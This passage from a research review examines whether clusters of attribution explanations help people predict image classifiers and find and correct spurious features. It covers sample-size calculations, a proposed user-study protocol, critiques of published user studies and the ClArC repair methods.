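With 20 items and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each condition then needs 353 × 2.9, or about 1,024 answers, which takes 52 people. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | People per condition |
|---|---|
| As above | 52 |
| Correlation of 0.05 | 35 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 85 |
| 40 items per person | 44 |
| A rise from 60% to 65% | 213 |

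Doubling the number of items reduces the required sample by only eight people per condition, because each extra answer from the same person adds less information than the one before. Detecting a rise half as large requires four times as many people.

Warren and colleagues' results imply a correlation of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. If all their participants had been equally good and all items equally hard, scores on 40 items would have had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual standard deviations were between 8.5 and 10.4 points. The correlation could be higher for a strategy display, since anyone who notices the copyright tag may get every item with a tag right. Assuming 0.1 is therefore sensible until a pilot study gives a better estimate.

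*Explanation Navigator* arrived at a similar number, 53 people per condition, by assuming a conventional "medium" effect. With two conditions, this is half a standard deviation of people's scores. But the standard deviation depends on the length of the test. Under the assumptions above, half a standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for a 20-item test and 13 for a 5-item test. It is better to decide how many points would matter in practice and calculate the sample size from that.

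Many studies are smaller than this. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that 81 had fewer than 100 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. Under the assumptions above, a study with 16 people in two conditions could reliably detect only a rise of about 23 points or more.

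The formula also leaves out differences between items. A display may help a lot with some pictures and not at all with others. Suppose its effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across pictures. If everyone answers the same 20 items, the power to draw conclusions about other pictures falls from 80% to about 54%, and recruiting more people does little to restore it. If each person instead gets 20 items drawn from a pool of 80, the power is about 72%.

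For complicated designs, researchers can simulate the whole study many times and count how often the analysis detects the effect. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* used this method to calculate a sample size of 85 people in each of four conditions.

### Analysis, preregistration and null results

If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, treating the 1,040 answers from 52 people as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7. A display with no effect would then produce a significant difference about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

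A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating how much people and items differ. For a right-or-wrong answer, a simple version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β_condition + u_person + v_item

where p is the probability of a correct answer, β is the average level in a condition, u is how much better or worse than average a person is, and v is how much easier or harder than average an item is. If the display may help more with some items than with others, the model needs another term that lets its effect vary between items. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' model had a term for each participant but none for each item, so their significance tests don't allow for a different choice of items. Hase and Bansal dealt with both by repeatedly drawing new samples of participants and items from their data and recalculating the results.

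Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting data. According to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), the plan should include the sample size, who may take part, the outcomes and the method of analysis. Machine learning conferences don't require preregistration, although many journals now do for field experiments. For strategy clusters, the plan should also fix the attribution method, the number of clusters, the pictures and the test items. Otherwise the researchers could try several clusterings and report only the one that helped people most.

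The plan must also name the main comparisons, because five conditions form ten pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive in more than a quarter of studies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting guide for AI evaluations, recommends explaining how the analysis handles multiple comparisons and dependent answers, and stating the smallest effect the study could detect.

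A non-significant result doesn't show that the display has no effect. In Hase and Bansal's study, combining several explanations changed accuracy on tabular data by 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to 11, so the combination could have helped or harmed accuracy substantially. Researchers should report the interval and compare it with the smallest improvement they would care about. With 52 people per condition, the interval extends about 7 points either way, so an observed rise of 1 point would rule out a true rise of 10 points but not one of 5.

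A null result is also uninformative if the task was too hard for any explanation to help. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing tools with explanations written by people. If participants who read a plain description of the strategies can't predict the model's behavior any better, the researchers should change the task before concluding that the display is at fault.

### A protocol for a strategy-cluster display

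The following protocol tests whether grouping by strategy helps lay people predict an image classifier's outputs. The numbers might change after a pilot study.

1. The researchers preregister the claim that people predict the model's answers better with strategy clusters than with either random groups or groups of similar pictures. Both differences must be significant. The smallest rise they want to detect is 10 percentage points.

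2. They train a network to distinguish two similar bird species, which participants know only as A and B. Before training, they add a small logo at varying positions to a third of the pictures of A. They then add the logo to new pictures that the network classifies as B, and continue only if at least 85% change to A. This ensures that there is at least one strategy to discover.

3. They compute concept relevances, as in PCX, because the logo has no fixed position. They form two clusters for each predicted class and test them for stability and faithfulness. If no cluster collects the pictures with the logo, they revise the method before recruiting anyone. After this step, the clusters stay as they are.

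4. They draw six pictures at random from each of the four clusters, including some that the network got wrong. The five conditions show these 24 pictures with the network's answers alone, with ungrouped heatmaps, in random groups with heatmaps, in groups of similar pictures with heatmaps, or in strategy clusters with heatmaps. Every group has six pictures with the same predicted class. To find similar pictures, the researchers use a different network. No condition shows cluster names or the true species.

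5. They prepare 80 test pictures, with 20 for each combination of true species and predicted class. Half of the pictures of B that the network calls A carry the logo. None of the pictures comes from the same series as a training picture.

6. In a pilot study, 30 people read a plain description of the strategies and another 30 see only the pictures and answers. If the description doesn't clearly help, the researchers revise the test. They also use the pilot to check their assumptions about differences between people and between items.

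7. They recruit 100 people per condition. With 90% power for each of the two main comparisons, the chance of detecting both rises is at least 80%. This takes 69 people per condition, or 98 if the effect varies between pictures by 15 points. Everyone passes a comprehension test before the random assignment. If a third fail, as in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, about 750 people have to start. Paying the 500 who continue £9 each, as in that study, costs £4,500.

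8. Participants study their material for ten minutes, then predict the network's answer for 20 test pictures, five from each combination. They see no heatmaps for these pictures and get no feedback, but they can look back at the training material. They have to choose A or B every time, and a small bonus rewards accuracy. Only afterwards do they rate their trust and satisfaction.

9. The researchers fit the mixed-effects model, with a term that lets the effect of each condition vary between pictures. They report both main differences in percentage points with confidence intervals, and give separate results for right predictions, wrong predictions and pictures with the logo. If strategy clusters beat random groups but not groups of similar pictures, they report that they found no added benefit from grouping by strategy. If neither difference is significant, they state which improvements the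 intervals rule out.

10. If the result is positive, they repeat the study with a second model that has no planted feature, since the logo may be easier to spot than most natural strategies. To support a claim about developers, they then ask developers to look for an unknown fault in several models, some of them sound.

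## Whether such explanations help people predict the model

No study in this section uses clusters of attributions or compares strategy clusters with both single explanations and random groups. In the two closest studies, people see something that several data points have in common and then predict a model's output.

### One explanation shared by a group

Warren and colleagues gave 207 people either individual explanations of an income model's predictions or explanations that each covered a group of five cases. The idea for group explanations came from focus groups with dairy farmers who were trying out a model that predicts disease in cows. The farmers said they would learn more about the pattern of illness in the herd from one explanation shared by several similar cows.

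The software forms each of these groups from a person and the four people with the most similar features who received the same prediction. For each of the five, it finds a change that would reverse the prediction, and it notes which features these changes involve most often, such as education and weekly hours. It then takes values for those features from real people with the opposite prediction, and keeps the pair of values that reverses the prediction for as many of the five as possible. The groups are not strategy clusters, because people are grouped by similar inputs and the model's decision strategy affects only the explanation they share.

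In the training phase, participants guessed whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the model's answer and an explanation. In the test phase, they guessed for 40 other people without feedback or explanations. The percentages of answers that matched the model's were as follows:

| Explanations during training | Participants | Training | Test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
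| Individual | 68 | 79.7 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Shared by five people | 70 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 4.9 |
| Shared, with a hint that the person belonged to a group | 69 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 3.4 |

Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.9%, a statistically significant increase. But the explanations may not have caused this, because everyone also saw 40 correct answers during training and every condition included explanations. The people in the test may also have been easier to judge.

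The three conditions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.84) or in improvement (p = 0.20). Based on the reported standard deviations, the 3.0-point gap in improvement between shared and individual explanations would be barely significant if it were the only comparison, but it is one of several. At test, the gap was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 5.5). The results are therefore compatible with shared explanations having either no benefit or a benefit of five points.

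Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements", based on a test of whether scores rise in a predicted order (p = 0.013). The predicted order was individual explanations, then shared ones, then shared ones with a hint. The average scores do not follow this order, because participants with the hint did slightly worse than those without it. The test also ranks the conditions separately on each of the 40 items and treats the rankings as independent. But the same people answered all the items, so a few unusually good participants could have raised their condition's rank on many of them.

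Warren and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect may have hidden a larger difference, because participants started at about 80%. Some of the remaining 20 points may also have been unattainable, since the researchers deliberately chose people whom the model classified with low confidence.

The most useful result for designers of strategy displays, from an exploratory analysis, is that participants tended to do better on groups whose members happened to appear close together in the random training order. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gaps separating a group's members was −0.43 with individual explanations, −0.38 with shared ones and −0.69 with the hint. None of these is significant at the 5% level, because with only eight groups a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.74.

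Warren and colleagues recommend showing the members of a group in an unbroken sequence. But this order also tended to help with individual explanations, so part of the benefit may come from seeing similar people together. A participant who has just learned the model's answer for one person can easily repeat it for a similar person. This is another reason to compare strategy clusters with groups of similar inputs.

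### Guessing the model's answer from a word cloud

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, tested groups of words that a language model represents in similar ways. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, replaces each word's activations in one layer with one of 400 vectors, which it learns so that they help reconstruct the activations in a later layer. Words that receive the same vector form a group. A word can belong to different groups in different contexts. For example, "entertainment" received one vector in a negative film review and another in a positive one.

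To explain a prediction, the researchers use an attribution method to find the word that contributed most to it, then show a word cloud of that word's group. In the study, 14 annotators saw word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Without seeing the sentence, they guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. They also did this with word clouds from a baseline method, which forms 400 groups by ordinary hierarchical clustering of the words' activations. The results were as follows:

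| Word clouds from | Correct guesses | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Average confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 78.2% | 0.864 | 8.4 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 54.1% | 0.59 | 6.0 |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the baseline's word clouds hardly helped. The 24-point difference comes from only 19 sentences. There were 266 guesses for each method, but the annotators mostly agreed, so their guesses about the same sentence were close to repetitions of each other. If they had all agreed on every sentence, the scores would correspond to about 15 correct sentences for CLVQ-VAE and 10 for the baseline. Even if CLVQ-VAE had been better on five sentences and worse on none, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06.

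The high agreement also includes shared mistakes. More than a fifth of the guesses with CLVQ-VAE were wrong, and for kappa to reach 0.864, nearly everyone must have given the same wrong answer on about three or four of the 19 sentences. In the slice study by Johnson and colleagues, too, a description that fitted its pictures well was no more likely to be correct.

The study does not show that annotators learned how the model behaves, because each word cloud explained the same prediction they had to guess. In one of the models, on average 69% of the words in a group came from reviews with the same label. Someone who has learned nothing about the model can guess the prediction from a cloud of mostly negative words. The study also had no condition that showed only the most important word, which might have been enough for annotators to guess correctly.

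Garg and colleagues argue that the word clouds reflect the model's own logic because annotators recovered its predictions even when these were wrong. But they report only that annotators recovered 78% of predictions overall, which doesn't show whether the word clouds revealed the model's mistakes. Annotators who recovered all of the model's correct predictions would have needed only slightly more than half of the wrong ones to reach 78%, and random guessing would give them half.

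### Studies of single explanations from 2020 to 2022

Researchers have studied explanations of single predictions for longer, and the early results were mixed. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and tabular data. They compared each participant's predictions of the model's output before and after seeing explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the output for edited inputs but saw explanations only for the originals, so the explanations could not reveal the answer.

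Only two methods clearly helped. LIME helped people predict outputs on tabular data, and a method that explains predictions by comparison with prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. The prototype result is encouraging for strategy displays, which also show prototypes, but it is weak evidence. Testing five methods on two kinds of data and two tasks gives 20 combinations, and at the 5% level, on average one would look effective by chance.

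The lack of clear results for the other methods is not strong evidence against them either. Hase and Bansal collected 1,103 responses in the forward test and 1,063 in the counterfactual test. If these were spread evenly over the methods and kinds of data, each combination had only about 110 responses per test. With so few, the tests would usually miss a real gain of five points.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study of heatmaps, with 1,150 participants. Control groups saw either no explanations or uninformative maps. Some heatmaps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves and of another that recognised leaves. None helped with a third classifier, which distinguished two kinds of fox. An analyst who had tested only one of these classifiers would have reached a misleading conclusion about heatmaps in general.

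In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps and prototypes with almost 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the right class, and the researchers compared their scores with chance. The explanations were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. So seeing an explanation of the test item doesn't always make the task trivial. People can add up five coloured bars, but they have no comparable rule for reading a heatmap or a set of matching image patches.

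### What people do with attributions

The clearest evidence of how people use attributions comes from CoAX, a 2026 study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues. Its 335 participants predicted the outputs of three models, for income, forest type and wine quality, which each used five features. Some participants saw attributions as coloured bars that pointed towards one of the two answers. Others saw how important each feature was but not which answer it favoured, and a third group saw no explanations.

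Each participant completed two sessions. A session began with ten training examples with feedback, followed by 18 test items with explanations and 18 without, in random order. The percentages of correct predictions were as follows:

| Explanations | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions in training and at test | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Importance in training and at test | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
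| Attributions in training only | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Importance in training only | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| None | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

For forest type, how well people predicted the model depended on whether they could see an explanation at test. With attributions, they correctly predicted 94.7% of the model's answers. When the researchers removed the attributions, the same people predicted 56.6%, slightly less than those who had never seen any. The people who had seen attributions had evidently learned how to read the bars but had learned very little about the model.

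On the other two datasets, people who had trained with attributions still did better once the attributions were removed, by 11.3 points for income and 5.4 for wine. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people trained with either kind of explanation generally did significantly better than those trained without, but their detailed tests support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for training with importance scores on wine.

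The small control group may explain why so few comparisons were significant. The researchers assigned about four people to importance scores and two to attributions for every person who got no explanations, because they wanted to study the different ways people used importance scores. This left roughly 16 people per dataset in the control group. Lasting benefits of five or ten points are therefore plausible, but the study can't confirm them.

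The researchers had first asked 20 students to think aloud, to find out how people reached their answers. Students who saw attributions added up the bars, often looking only at the longest ones. Of those who saw importance scores, some remembered earlier cases in which the important features had similar values, and some worked out the missing directions themselves and then added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Students without explanations picked a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest.

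Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these methods into a model of the participants. It assumes that people compare a new case x with remembered examples x′, and gives each example the weight

S(x, x′) = exp(−α·d(x, x′) + A), with A = −0.5 · ln Δt

Here d is the distance between the two cases, α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Δt is the time since the person saw the example. If two examples are equally similar but one is four times as old, the older one has half the weight. The probability that the person answers "type 1" is type 1's share of the total weight. If the person remembers two type 1 examples with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and one type 2 example with a weight of 0.2, the probability is 80%. For people who add up bars, the model instead converts the sum of the bars into a probability.

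The researchers identified which way of reasoning best fitted each participant's answers. For about 14% of participants, this was random guessing. Of the others, everyone who could see attributions appeared to add them up. Once the attributions were gone, 32% to 65% still tried to reconstruct the sum from memory, depending on the dataset, and the rest relied on a few fixed features. With importance scores in view, 22% to 35% seemed to ignore them.

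The reliability of these shares depends on how well CoAX fits participants' answers. For participants who saw attributions, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for a small neural network. However, on a score that penalises models for having more adjustable parameters, the neural network and a simple nearest-neighbour method both fitted these participants better than CoAX did. The shares are therefore plausible estimates rather than observations of how people reasoned.

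The researchers also used the model to simulate studies they had not run. When simulated participants could see attributions during the test, those who had seen one training example did as well as those who had seen 13. Without attributions, accuracy rose with more examples and then levelled off. Bin Rawshan and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses for future studies. If they hold for real people, a test that shows attributions measures almost nothing of what people learned in training.

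### Pictures that represent a whole class

Some displays summarise a class in one synthetic picture. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts such a picture until its activations are distributed like those of real photographs of the class. In a user study, 58 people rated how well a picture matched a class name and how well pictures for single neurons matched real image patches. They also described a picture in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the true class name. VITAL did better than the older methods on all three tasks.

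None of these tasks asked participants to predict the network's output. They measure whether people recognise the class, which can differ from whether people understand the network. Suppose a network recognises horses by a copyright tag. A picture of a horse would score highly on all the tasks that use the class name, while a picture of the tag would score badly even though it would reveal the fault. VITAL's method could well produce the picture of a horse, since it draws on photographs of horses.

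### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these studies comes from whether participants could see explanations while making their predictions. The two highest scores in the tables above, 94.7% and 85.8%, come from participants who could see attributions for the item they were predicting. Effects were smaller or uncertain when people predicted new cases without explanations, as in the studies by Warren and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal. Strategy clusters are meant to teach people about the model's general behaviour, so results from predictions made without explanations are the better guide to what the clusters might achieve.

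Results also depend on how well people can guess the model's answer without explanations. Warren and colleagues and Bin Rawshan and colleagues both used census data on income. Participants in the Warren study were right about 80% of the time during training, while those in the Bin Rawshan study who saw no explanations were right 68% of the time at test. One likely reason for the difference is that Warren and colleagues used only cases the model had classified correctly, so general knowledge of pay usually led to the model's answer. A harder task leaves more room for improvement, but explanations may still not help. When the task involved forest type, people who saw no explanations were right only 58% of the time, and training with attributions didn't improve people's predictions afterwards.

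Explanations of images often show which region the model used but not which features in it mattered. The region can be enough to tell how a model separates huskies from wolves. If the heatmap covers the snow behind the animal, people can guess that the model relies on snow. But if the heatmaps for both kinds of fox cover the face, people still don't know whether the model uses the ears, the colour or the shape of the muzzle. This is a likely reason why heatmaps failed on the foxes. Strategy clusters might do better, because seeing several pictures side by side could help people spot what the highlighted regions have in common. They would be less useful if the regions shared several features, such as large ears and pale fur.

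The direction of an attribution also matters. On the forest type task, people scored 94.7% when they could see signed attributions but only 61.7% when they could see importance scores. Many heatmaps leave out negative values, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspect makes them harder to interpret. In a display of strategy clusters, negative values might show that a feature counts against the class in one group and for it in another.

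An explanation can also be easy to follow but wrong about the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares how people understand two kinds of explanation, notes that a participant's answer can match the model itself or only the simpler model that the explanation describes. Someone who follows an inaccurate explanation perfectly will match the simpler model but mispredict the real one. This may partly explain why people in CoAX who had attributions in view did best on forest type. The forest explanations used SHAP, whose scores add up to the model's output apart from a constant, while the income and wine explanations used LIME, which only approximates that output. However, the datasets and models also differed.

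A study of strategy clusters could record both kinds of match. Suppose a cluster suggests that a logo leads to answer A. If participants choose A for pictures with the logo and the network does not, they have read the display correctly, but the display misrepresents the network. If the network chooses A and participants do not, they have missed or forgotten the logo. Both errors would lower overall accuracy in the same way, but fixing the first requires a more faithful grouping, while fixing the second requires a clearer display.

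Memory limits how much people can learn from single explanations. In CoAX, participants had ten training examples per session and could not look back at them during the test. A strategy display condenses hundreds of predictions into a few groups and can stay open while people work, so it might help where a sequence of single explanations did not.

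## Whether they help people find and correct faults

Someone can predict a model's answers without noticing that anything is wrong with it. To correct a fault, a person has to notice that the model relies on something it shouldn't, identify what that is, and change the model without damaging the rest of it. A display can help with one step and fail at the next. With the horse classifier, an analyst might notice that some heatmaps light up along the bottom edge but wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass. Retraining it on pictures without grass would leave it still relying on the copyright tag.

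### Noticing a fault without a warning

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of them sound and some trained to rely on an accidental signal. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on accidental signals and did not warn the other group.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the picture. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that somebody has chosen beforehand, such as floppy ears. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affects the model's error on a given picture. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not)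 to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were as follows, with asterisks for the conditions that the researchers report as statistically significant:

| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

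Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the faulty models. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV explanations rejected them.

The table is slightly more favourable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 on a five-point scale, while people who saw any explanation gave them a 3. Influence functions lowered the rating of the sound models just as much, so they seem only to have made people wary. But SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the faulty models a point below the sound ones. For TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, which suggests that it made people more suspicious of every model rather than better at telling them apart. Medians on such a short scale are too coarse to settle whether explanations helped people recognise faulty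 models.

Deployment ratings also measure only indirectly whether people notice a fault. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who gave a faulty model a 3 or a 4 may therefore have noticed the fault and decided it didn't matter.

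### What the explanations contained

Adebayo and colleagues also measured, without participants, whether the explanations contained the information people needed. They trained sound and faulty models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The accidental signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak resemblance and anything above 0.75 as a strong one.

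For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method, to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Anyone who looked at the heatmap for a tagged X-ray could therefore see the fault. With the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, so even an attentive reader would have had little evidence of the fault.

The heatmaps also raised false alarms, which could easily lead an analyst to judge a sound model faulty. When the researchers gave tagged hand X-rays to sound models, which ignore the tag, the similarity of the resulting heatmaps to the ideal one was still 0.46 to 0.61. For dog photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.81.

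The researchers compared the heatmaps of sound and faulty models on untagged pictures, to imitate an analyst who has no tagged ones. High similarity would mean that the faulty model's heatmaps don't reveal the fault. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The lower values are weak by the researchers' own rule, which fits poorly with their conclusion that the heatmaps give no sign of an unknown tag. The difference would hardly help an analyst, though, because analysts don't normally have a sound copy of the model for comparison, and the heatmaps of two networks can differ for harmless reasons.

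TCAV raised no false alarms in these tests. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it didn't detect the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores of sound and faulty models did not differ significantly. A user who doesn't think to test for a tag therefore won't learn from TCAV that there is one.

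### Why a warning overstates a tool's value

Someone using TCAV has to think of the tag, collect pictures that show it and test the class it goes with. Heatmap users can find it only if they open a picture that contains it and explain the score for the right class. Telling study participants about the tag removes the hardest part of this work. Such a study measures how well a tool helps people confirm a suspicion, which is useful, but developers usually also want the tool to point them to faults they didn't already suspect.

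Demonstrations by a tool's own developers, such as Schoop and colleagues' search for the watermark they had planted, have the same weakness.

### Identifying the feature

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people can tell which features a model uses. They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also somewhat correlated with the class, but its posture and the background colour were not.

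The researchers generated the pictures themselves, so they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the network. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the animal's colour 7.1%, the block shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%. The background's effect had no consistent direction. A straight-line fit explained less than 1% of the variation in the score when the background changed, compared with 75% for colour and 31% for shape.

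In the main study, 240 people saw 50 pictures in one of three displays. A simple grid sorted the pictures into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, and showed no explanations. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which each row showed one animal changing gradually until the network's answer changed. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, with rows of pictures in which the relevant regions were highlighted. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

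| Attribute | Relevant to the model | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100 | 45.8 |
| Animal's colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). They helped people find the legs and the colour, but led more people to suspect the background. These comparisons of single attributes were not preregistered. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed that they had misunderstood the task or copied their text, including 18 of the 80 people with counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 with the grid. This imbalance may have biased the results in favour of the counterfactuals.

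The written answers help explain the mistakes about the background. The counterfactuals changed the background by only 0.045, compared with 0.440 on the same scale for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned the background change, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background mattered. Even a small change to an irrelevant feature can therefore make people wrongly suspect that the feature matters.

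Strategy displays may mislead people as the concepts did, because they also show rows of pictures with highlighted regions. Guessing would have given 50%, but more than 80% of those who saw the concepts wrongly thought that the background was relevant, so the concepts misled people. The highlighting usually covered the whole animal, and colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so nobody could tell which of them mattered. The concepts themselves were part of the problem, because they correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34).

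People also expected every picture to support a hypothesis. Some saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour was irrelevant, although a colour bias only has to make one answer more likely. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Readers of a strategy cluster could make the same mistake if a few members lack the feature the others share, so it might help to show how many members have it.

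The task was still easier than finding an unknown fault, because the questions named the five attributes. Participants had to consider the background even if they had never thought about it before.

### Could grouping help?

Neither study tested strategy clusters, so this is an inference. Grouping could plausibly help analysts notice faults, because they would not have to open the right pictures by luck. Suppose a tag appears in 2% of a class's pictures and an analyst looks at 20 random heatmaps. The analyst has a 33% chance of seeing at least one tag, but only a 6% chance of seeing two or more, enough to form a pattern. Clustering the whole class covers every tagged picture, and if the tagged pictures fall into one group, the analyst sees them side by side without having to think of tags first.

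This works only if the attributions reveal the signal and the clustering separates it. Heatmaps hardly marked the blurred background, so clustering them would probably not reveal it either. Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, a method that cuts pictures into segments and clusters them into concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A tool that groups image segments, such as IMACS, could fail for the same reason, although IMACS cuts pictures up differently.

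Even a visible signal may not form a group of its own, and a clear group may exaggerate how much a network relies on the signal. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* shows both problems in a simple test with coloured digits. The researchers trained ten networks, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit for each. Five relied heavily on the colour, with an accuracy below 30% when every test digit was coloured, and their heatmaps split clearly into coloured and white digits. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for 8s, but its heatmaps showed no such split. The network trained with coloured 1s relied on the colour comparatively little, yet its heatmaps did split.

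The most distinct group is not necessarily the suspicious one. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two groups that stood out most showed good examples of trunks. The third showed bare male upper bodies, which the researchers considered an accidental feature. They noticed this group because of the display, but had to decide for themselves that something was wrong with it.

Grouping is less likely to help people identify a feature that occupies the same pixels as other features. To identify it, they need pictures in which only one feature changes, as in the counterfactuals.

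### From a suspicious cluster to a repaired model

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes most fully how to use a cluster to correct a classifier. After SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of a class, a person looks through the clusters and picks one that seems to show an artefact, such as a watermark. The pictures in that cluster serve as examples with the artefact, and other pictures of the class serve as examples without it.

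Next, the researchers built a model of the artefact. When it was a watermark that always looked the same, they cut it out of one picture so that they could blend it into others. An artefact such as a mannequin's head has no fixed shape or position, so they represented it as a direction v in the space of one layer's activations, called a concept activation vector. To find v, they recorded the layer's activations for both sets of examples and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights give v. Moving a picture's activations along v should make the network respond as if the artefact were present.

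The researchers then used one of two repairs. Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) adds the artefact at random to training examples of every class and continues training the network. Because the artefact then appears in every class, it no longer helps the network predict any of them, and training favours other features.

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) needs no further training. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations x with

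h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here v has length 1, I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of the clean pictures. The formula sets the amount of artefact in every picture to the clean average and leaves all directions at right angles to v unchanged. For example, a layer might have one channel for the tag and one for the horse, with clean pictures averaging (0, 5). If v is (1, 0), the formula changes a tagged picture's activations from (6, 10) to (0, 10), which removes the tag and keeps the horse.

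### Accuracy before and after

The researchers again used digits with a colour artefact to test A-ClArC. Before the repair, all networks were about 99% accurate on test data like the training data. When every test digit was coloured, some networks lost little accuracy, but others fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. After the repair, all of them stayed near 99% on the ordinary data and were almost as accurate on the coloured data.

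The results on ImageNet were less uniform. The researchers used 100 classes and compared each repaired network with one that had received the same extra training on unaltered pictures. When they blended a jigsaw puzzle's cutting pattern into every test picture, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, while the repaired network's recovered to about 50%. The repair also clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. It made little or no difference for several smaller artefacts, including a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but these had little effect on the comparison network. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not visibly decline for any artefact.

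For P-ClArC, the researchers report class scores, scaled so that the largest score for each picture is 1. In one test, they added the direction for a mannequin's head, an artefact of the class "stole", to the activations of every picture. The average score for the right class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Repairing the model with P-ClArC brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. On unaltered pictures, the repair changed the average scores by no more than 0.03.

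This test is partly circular, since the repair removes the same direction that the test adds. The repair would pass the test even if that direction represented something other than a mannequin's head. The researchers therefore also looked at heatmaps to see what each direction responded to and what the repaired network still used.

These checks revealed failures that the accuracy figures did not show. The network repaired with A-ClArC for a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas did far better than the comparison network on the altered data, but its heatmaps showed that it still used part of the pattern. In the class "stole", every picture in a cluster with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Applying P-ClArC at a late layer made the network rely less on the stole itself and apparently more on the corners. The repair method could not distinguish the artefact from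 the other features these pictures shared, and a person viewing the cluster might not be able to either.

### Damage to the rest of the model

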